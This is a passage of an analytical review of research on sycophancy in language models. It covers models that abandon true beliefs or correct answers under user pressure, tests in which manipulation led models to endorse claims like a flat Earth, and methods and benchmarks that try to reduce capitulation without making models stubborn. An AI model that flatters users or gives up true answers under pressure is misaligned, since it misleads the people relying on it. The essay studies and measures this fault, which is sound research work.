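In the last study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one division for over two decades. The executive held stock options that depended on the division, was going through a divorce, and was paying for a child's college education. On average, the model gave the failing division 68.95% of a $50 million budget. The study had no comparison condition without these pressures, and the options gave the executive a selfish reason to support the division. The result therefore shows that the model can play a compromised executive, but not that past investment biases its judgement.

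Barkett and colleagues present their work as the first on escalation of commitment in language models, but an earlier survey had included it. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases in management decisions, comparing each model's answers to two nearly identical prompts. For escalation, the prompts differed in who was responsible for the earlier decision. They found every bias in at least some of the models. This is compatible with o4-mini cutting its losses, since a bias can affect some models and not others. The survey's models are now more than two years old, and Barkett and colleagues tested only one, so neither result is much evidence of how current models invest.

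### Beliefs that people would protect

People keep some beliefs even when they can't answer an argument against them. Someone who can't rebut a clever case for a flat Earth will usually assume that it contains a mistake. Bayes' rule often supports this, because a hidden flaw in one argument is far more probable than an error in all of geography. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for beliefs held this firmly in language models. They call a belief "core" if many other beliefs depend on it, not merely because it is certain.

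The researchers tried to make models give up five facts: that the Earth is round, that the Apollo landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is Spain's capital and that 2 + 2 = 4. They used four kinds of pressure and never offered evidence about the fact itself. They told the model that it only repeats patterns from its training text, asked it to trust them as a friend or partner, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing. A model counted as giving way if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgement.

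The first group consisted of eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All eight gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship or partnership were enough. GPT-4o wrote "The Earth is flat" and then described how the horizon and the sun would look on a flat Earth.

The second group, from February 2026, included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Some of these models pointed out the manipulation and kept the fact even when the user threatened to end the conversation. Sokol and colleagues call this increased "stubbornness", but keeping a true belief when the user offers pressure and no evidence is firmness. The researchers still got every model to give in. The most resistant ones first conceded that their confidence was only a product of training, then applied that concession to the fact in question, and some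 gave in only after the researchers criticised how they argued. More than four months of progress separates the two groups, because the first included models as old as GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

The test was designed to find failures and can't show how common they are. Each model had five conversations per fact, and a failure in any one of them counted. Some of the examples are weak. In one, GPT-4o called it "reasonable" to accept the user's claim about the Moon landing but did not endorse the claim. The paper describes the procedure both as a fixed series of 20 challenges and as a conversation that was adapted to each model's replies and stopped at the first failure. If the researchers adapted it, the number of turns a model lasted depends partly on how they chose to challenge it.

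People can keep a belief while admitting that they can't answer the argument against it. Sokol and colleagues note that none of the models did this at the point of giving way, but that is true by definition, because a model that did so would not have counted as giving way. They did not test people, though they suggest giving people the same script and expect them to respond this way more often.

### A motive, an inference or a continuation

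GPT-4o's ratings moved towards an essay it had just written, and its statements about the Earth moved towards concessions it had just made. In both cases, recent text in the conversation outweighed what the model had learned in training. A general motive for consistency doesn't explain this well, because a person who wanted to be consistent would have at least as much reason to defend the older and better-supported belief. Recent text doesn't always have the most influence, however, since Gemma usually kept a visible earlier answer when a later message opposed it.

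Three explanations remain for cases in which a model does stick to its own words. It might have a motive, meaning an internal state that arises when its statements conflict and pushes it to remove the conflict. It might infer its opinion from its own replies, as Bem thought people do. Or it might continue the conversation the way similar texts in its training data continue, without representing itself. *AI Through the Human Lens* (Kundu and Goswami, 2025) tested several models for dissonance and found that they contradicted themselves. Such contradictions alone don't favour the first explanation, because dissonance theory concerns how people get rid of contradictions.

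The second and third explanations are hard to separate in a language model. A writer who volunteers to praise Putin is more likely to admire him than one who does so under orders, so a model that predicts the volunteer's next words well will predict a higher rating. Bem's observers made the same inference about strangers. Calling the result a "context window effect" doesn't show which explanation is right. Cummins and colleagues point out that everything in a conversation affects a model through its context, and a motive, if there is one, would also work that way.

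Current evidence gives little reason to assume that language models have a motive for sticking to their earlier answers. Kumaran and colleagues inferred a drive for self-consistency from their authorship control, but that control also changed how reliable the earlier answer seemed. The choice effect in GPT-4o is more likely to reflect such a drive, and several experiments could test whether it does.

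In the simplest experiment, researchers would take an essay that GPT-4o was instructed to write, replace the instruction with one that offers a choice, and ask for the ratings. The essay would be identical in both versions, so any difference in the ratings would have to come from the record of the choice.

Researchers could also vary choice and authorship together, which neither team did in its main experiments. GPT-4o would read an essay by another writer who had either volunteered or followed orders, and then give its own ratings. If the other writer's choice changed GPT-4o's ratings as much as GPT-4o's own choice had, the effect would not depend on GPT-4o justifying its own action or inferring its own opinion. In a separate test based on Bem's, GPT-4o would predict the other writer's ratings. If it predicted a larger shift for volunteers than for writers who followed orders, it would have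 the knowledge to produce the choice effect without any motive.

A test for a motive should offer another way to satisfy it. Dissonance researchers have reported that people change their attitudes less if they can first affirm something they value. If a model has a similar motive, having it first write about an unrelated value should shrink the choice effect, while the other two explanations give no clear reason to expect this. The model may have read about that finding too, so it would be best to test one trained on text without any psychology of dissonance. If the choice effect disappeared in that model, GPT-4o probably learned it from published experiments. Researchers could also look in the activations for a state that rises when statements conflict and falls once the model resolves the conflict, then alter that state, as Yang and Jia did with their measure of belief.

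Researchers could test separately for belief perseverance by giving a model false scores for its work, asking it in half the conversations to explain them, and then revealing that the scores were random. The model's later estimates of its ability should match those of a copy that never saw any scores. If they don't, researchers could delete only the explanation to see whether the belief rests on the reasons the model wrote for it, as psychologists suspect it does in people.

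## Whether curing capitulation makes models stubborn

Training a model to resist pressure may also make it ignore good evidence. The risk depends on whether capitulation and over-stubbornness are opposite ends of one tendency (how readily a model changes its answer) or two separate faults. If they are opposite ends of one tendency, reducing either makes the other worse, but if they are separate, a model can learn to tell good reasons from bad ones and improve on both.

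The same model can both capitulate and be stubborn. In the medical test used for the Sticky Incorrect Ratio, GPT-5 gave up most of its right answers but kept nearly a third of its wrong ones. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, Gemma's two biases partly cancelled out, so correcting only one could have made its answers worse.

### Following users and following better sources

Shapira and colleagues argue that the same tendency leads models to revise their answers usefully in light of new text and to capitulate when they give the user's word too much weight. The researchers added a sentence to multiple-choice questions that endorsed an option the model would otherwise reject, and attributed it to the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool. Models followed credible sources much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a professor backed different wrong answers,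 models that changed their answer mostly sided with the professor. Models also followed the user's false belief about as often when told that only a private grader would see the answer, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the user being there to approve.

The next comparison included questions that the model had first answered wrongly, where the added sentence pointed to the right answer. Claude Opus 5 was reluctant to change its answer, even when a change was warranted. It followed the user 21% of the time and a source described as trustworthy 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus's lower rate of following the user therefore does not by itself show that it is more reliable.

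Neither model's rate is ideal. Half of the suggestions were wrong, so Sonnet must have given up nearly all of its right answers when a credible source contradicted them. Opus was harder to persuade, but it also responded less to the quality of the source. Replacing the user with a trustworthy source raised its rate by 6 percentage points, compared with 20 for Sonnet.

Opus may have been more confident in its first answers. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that an answer changes only when the influence of a suggestion outweighs how firmly the model held the answer, so how often a model changes its answers depends on both. Suppose two models receive evidence that is ten times as likely if their answer is wrong as if it is right. By Bayes' rule, a model that starts at 60% confidence should drop to 13%, and one that starts at 99% should drop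 to 91%. Only the first should change its answer, although both give the evidence the same weight.

To deal with this problem, Shapira and colleagues also compared each model with itself. They added standing instructions that warned against agreeing too readily with users but didn't mention other sources. The models then followed both users and reliable sources less. The two drops had a correlation of 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two small open models, where the researchers also tried steering. Larger drops in one tended to come with larger drops in the other, though the two weren't necessarily equal in size. The instructions may also have made the models hold their first answers more firmly, in which case this comparison doesn't fully separate influence from firmness.

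### Removing a thousand weights

Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user. For each weight w (one of the model's parameters), they estimated how setting it to zero would affect those replies:

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the loss, which is high when the model assigns a reply low probability, and ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with w. A large positive score means removing the weight should make the model less likely to give in. The researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary questions and instructions, then zeroed 1,000 of the highest-scoring weights that remained, out of billions in the model.

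After pruning, Llama gave in 48.6% of the time when users pushed back on its answers, down from 84.7%. Removing 1,000 similar weights at random made no difference, and the targeted pruning left most other abilities nearly intact. However, it also made both models respond less to experts, textbooks and tools, even though the researchers had not used such examples to choose the weights.

This side effect was larger in Llama than in Qwen. In Llama, pruning reduced the pull of a user's wrong answer by 35% and the pull of a reliable source's right answer by 53%, measured in log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. Pruning therefore weakened useful updating more than the capitulation it was meant to reduce. In Qwen, the reductions were 42% and 25%, respectively.

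Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. About 39% of the weights selected in Llama and 30% of those in Qwen were the same as before. Rerunning the original selection with different examples produced an overlap of 85% in Llama and 70% in Qwen, while weights selected for recalling facts overlapped by about 1%.

The pruning is good evidence that some weights contribute to both behaviours. It doesn't show that a single tendency controls both, because most of the selected weights differed. The shared weights might also act before any judgement, for example by registering which option a message supports. Pruning them could then make a model miss good and bad objections alike, even if it could still tell apart the ones it registered. The prompts also asked for only an option letter, so the models couldn't reason in writing about whether the claim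 was credible.

### Training against capitulation

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou et al., 2026) used a two-turn test. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked "Are you sure?". If the first answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. The table gives averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Right answers abandoned under pressure | Wrong answers corrected after the note |
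|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% |

The models that resisted pressure better also corrected fewer errors, which fits the idea that capitulation and openness to evidence are one tendency. But from the top of the table to the bottom, the capitulation rate falls by 56.5 points and the correction rate by only 10.4, so a model can be much less prone to capitulation and only slightly less open to evidence.

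Ma and colleagues then tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. Training models to keep right answers under pressure reduced capitulation in 12 of 16 combinations of model and question set. In nine of those 12, models also corrected wrong answers less often after a neutral reference note, after the same note presented as the user's own claim, or both. On fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 abandoned right answers 32.9 points less often after training, but corrected wrong ones 53.7 points less often after a neutral note. On questions about lesser-known people and things, it abandoned right answers 41.9 points less often and corrected wrong ones 9.6 points more often.

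In nine of the 16 combinations, training on both goals together improved resistance without lowering either measure of updating, so the trade-off is common but not inevitable. The trade-off also appeared when the researchers trained models only on the better replies and when they steered the models' activations.

To explain it, Ma and colleagues looked for the parts of each model that most affected the two behaviours. The behaviours shared 38 to 90% of their 50 most important neurons, depending on the model and the questions. On one question set, they also shared 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The average directions in which pressure and evidence shifted the activations had a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

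These comparisons probably overstate how much the behaviours have in common. Both measured the change when a second message was added to the conversation, so a general response to any follow-up would count towards both behaviours. A neutral message such as "Please answer again" would be a better baseline. *Room to Reconsider* gives another reason for caution. It withdrew its measurement of a 0.785 cosine between two similar directions because shuffling the labels still gave cosines of 0.6 to 0.9.

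Ma and colleagues also removed the part that the two directions shared, then steered with what remained. Ten of the 36 settings then improved both measures of updating without increasing capitulation, up from five. These gains are modest, and they are uncertain because the test had only 120 questions. Llama 3.1's best result was a 9.4-point drop in capitulation, or about five answers.

### Room to reason

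The case for two faults comes from *Room to Reconsider*, which challenged four small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before their final answer. The limit was 1,024 tokens for long replies and 96 for short ones (256 for OLMo 2).

| Model and questions | Right answers abandoned, short replies | Right answers abandoned, long replies | Wrong answers corrected, short replies | Wrong answers corrected, long replies |
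|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, academic subjects | 8.4% | 13.6% | 12.3% | 43.2% |
| Qwen3 8B, academic subjects | 13.0% | 12.6% | 21.8% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3 4B, school science | 3.6% | 3.6% | 21.3% | 49.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B, academic subjects | 16.9% | 19.7% | 27.3% | 33.7% |

On the science questions, Qwen3 4B corrected more than twice as many errors with long replies, but it didn't abandon right answers any more often. If one tendency governed both kinds of change, both should have increased.

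A test on the models' activations supported the same conclusion. A classifier learned from the activations to predict which wrong answers a model would correct, and was then tested on predicting which right answers it would abandon. Adding the classifier's score to the model's confidence improved these predictions when replies were short, but not when they were long. The activations came from before the reply, so its length could not have affected them, and the reasoning must have made the difference.

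Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and k is the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

Δ = (1 − a)c − ak

This is positive when a is below c/(c + k), the break-even accuracy. On the science questions, OLMo 2 corrected 36.8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 12.8% of its right ones, so its break-even accuracy was 0.368/(0.368 + 0.128), or 74.2%. It started above that, at 76.6%, and its accuracy fell 1.2 points after the challenge, although a loss this small could be due to chance. Qwen3 4B started at 85.9% on the same questions, below its break-even accuracy of 93.2%, and gained 3.9 points. In Saadat and Nemzer's test, GPT-5.2 started at 66.5%, far above its break-even accuracy of about 14%.

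The conflict with Shapira and colleagues' results may arise partly because their models replied with only a letter. Feng and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning protected right answers from a misleading hint more than it protected wrong ones, so reasoning doesn't make a model resist every change equally.

The studies also tested different kinds of useful change. A model that corrects itself after "Are you sure?" works out the answer again, while a model that follows a textbook relies on a source. Reasoning may help a model tell good changes from bad ones when it rechecks its own answer, yet still leave it too trusting or too sceptical of sources. Running Shapira and colleagues' test with full replies would show whether this happens. *Room to Reconsider* did not include such a test, and none of its models had more than 8 billion parameters. Its attempts to steer the models also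 failed to reduce one fault without worsening the other. In Qwen3 4B without written reasoning, the setting that eliminated abandoned answers also cut corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%.

### Reducing both faults at once

A method could try to reduce both faults by treating different parts of the message differently. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that takes this approach, SPAE, and a benchmark, CoPE-Bench. The benchmark presents each question in six versions: alone, with a right or wrong claim from the user, with a passage that supports or contradicts the right answer, and with both a wrong claim and a contradicting passage. In the last version, the original answer, the user's answer and the passage's answer all differ, so researchers can see which one the model follows.

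SPAE first asks the model to quote the parts of the message that apply pressure and the parts that give relevant information. It then changes the model's attention, the shares that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. If some tokens have a total share s, multiplying their weight by λ gives them a new share of

s′ = λs / [1 + (λ − 1)s]

For example, with λ at 0.3, the share of a user's claim drops from 20% to about 7%. SPAE reduces the share of the pressure this way and increases the share of the information. The table compares SPAE with other methods on Qwen3.5 9B.

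| Method | Followed the user's wrong claim | Followed the contradicting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 24.5% | 50.5% |
| Rewriting the input to filter it (S2A) | 9.3% | 31.3% |
| Decoding that favours the context (CAD) | 42.6% | 53.8% |
| Amplifying selected text (AutoPASTA) | 30.8% | 58.2% |
| SPAE | 6.0% | 60.2% |
| SPAE applied to random tokens | 30.2% | 42.0% |

Filtering the input reduced both rates and favouring the context raised both, as we would expect if a single tendency drove both. SPAE moved the rates in opposite directions, and the random-token result shows that the choice of text mattered.

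SPAE reduced stubbornness less than this table suggests. When the user's claim conflicted with a passage, the unmodified model followed the passage 44.0% of the time and the user 22.5%. In the remaining 33.5%, it kept its original answer or gave some other answer. With SPAE, the model followed the passage 58.2% of the time and the user 5.5%, and the remainder rose slightly to 36.3%. SPAE therefore mainly shifted answers from the user's claim to the passage. When the model saw only the passage, it followed it 62.1% of the time with SPAE, only 5 points more than the 57.1% without it.

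The contradicting passages were also deliberately false, and the test used only questions that the model had first answered correctly. For questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the passage was a short note presenting a wrong option as fact. The benchmark counts a model as stubborn if it keeps the right answer despite such a note, but this may be firmness rather than stubbornness, as with Yan and colleagues' false corrections.

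Pressure and evidence may also be hard to separate in real conversations, since a user's argument can contain both. SPAE requires access to the model's internal workings, so ordinary users of a commercial chatbot can't apply it.

### Instructions that overshoot

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to be sycophantic. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on debatable yes/no questions, followed by a remark such as "It is certainly the case" or its opposite. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their score is

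S = log₁₀ [P(yes | user suggests yes) / P(yes | user suggests no)]

If a model says yes 60% of the time when the user suggests yes and 30% when the user suggests no, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A score of zero means the suggestion has no overall effect, and a negative score means the model tends to disagree with the user.

The instruction "Do not be sycophantic" made Llama 4 Scout agree with users more, but Bhalla and Gligorić report that it made Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagree too much. The evidence is clearer for Haiku, because they also say Opus's score approached zero without reaching it. Haiku tended to disagree with strongly worded suggestions even without any instruction.

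A longer prompt asked the models to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. It brought most scores close to zero but overcorrected Haiku. With moderately worded suggestions, Haiku's average fell from about zero to −0.24, which means it said yes about 58% as often when the user suggested yes as when the user suggested no. Haiku's answers still depended on the user's opinion, but this isn't over-stubbornness because Haiku had no earlier answer to keep.

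Bhalla and Gligorić tested whether the model still responded to evidence under the longer prompt, but only in Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the suggested answer was yes, Sonnet answered yes about 42% of the time without evidence, 57 to 59% with supporting evidence and 28 to 32% with opposing evidence. It therefore still responded to evidence, although Sonnet had also written that evidence.

Instructions can have other drawbacks. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that a warning against sycophancy often reduced wrong agreement with users. But with reasoning off, it also turned 21.8% of DeepSeek's right answers and 20.9% of Doubao's into expressions of uncertainty. One of Shapira and colleagues' prompts told models to check a user's claims before agreeing. It lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 62.4% to 37.2%, even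 though those questions contained no claims to check.

An instruction may work better if it explains what should count as a reason to change an answer. He and colleagues tried a prompt, given after the model had answered, that distinguished relevant information from unsupported claims. When relevant information competed with an unsupported claim, Qwen3.5 9B followed the information 52.6% of the time with this prompt and 30.1% without it. SPAE raised the figure to 75.1%.

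### What a fair test must report

Current models can do well on tests of capitulation alone. In one part of *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering problems about forces in structures, a student presents correct work but insists it is wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the work in 96.5% of cases, Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5% and Claude Opus 5 in 90.5%. But a model that approved everything would score 100% on this part, so the benchmark also tests whether models detect errors.

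A fair test of how well models revise their answers needs to measure at least two rates: how often they change an answer when the evidence warrants it (justified change) and how often they do so when nothing warrants it (unjustified change).

Suppose a new training method lowers unjustified change from 40% to 10%. If justified change falls only from 80% to 75%, the model has become much more selective. If it falls from 80% to 30%, most of its apparent firmness is a general reluctance to change its answers. A test that reports only unjustified change would score both outcomes the same.

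How often a model yields to pressure and how often it resists evidence should be measured on the same questions. Ma and colleagues applied pressure to right answers and offered evidence against wrong ones, so the two groups of questions probably differed in difficulty. CoPE-Bench avoided this problem, but only by using false passages against right answers. A better design would challenge every first answer, right or wrong, with a bare objection in one copy of the conversation and strong evidence for another answer in a second copy. Questions about invented facts would help, because the model could not have better evidence from its training.

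The test should also allow full replies and include a neutral request to answer again, the kind of control Jawaid and colleagues used. It should record separately whether a model dropped its old answer and whether it found the right one. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), a study of models that process audio, notes that a successful correction requires the model both to take up the user's signal and to use the evidence to revise its answer.
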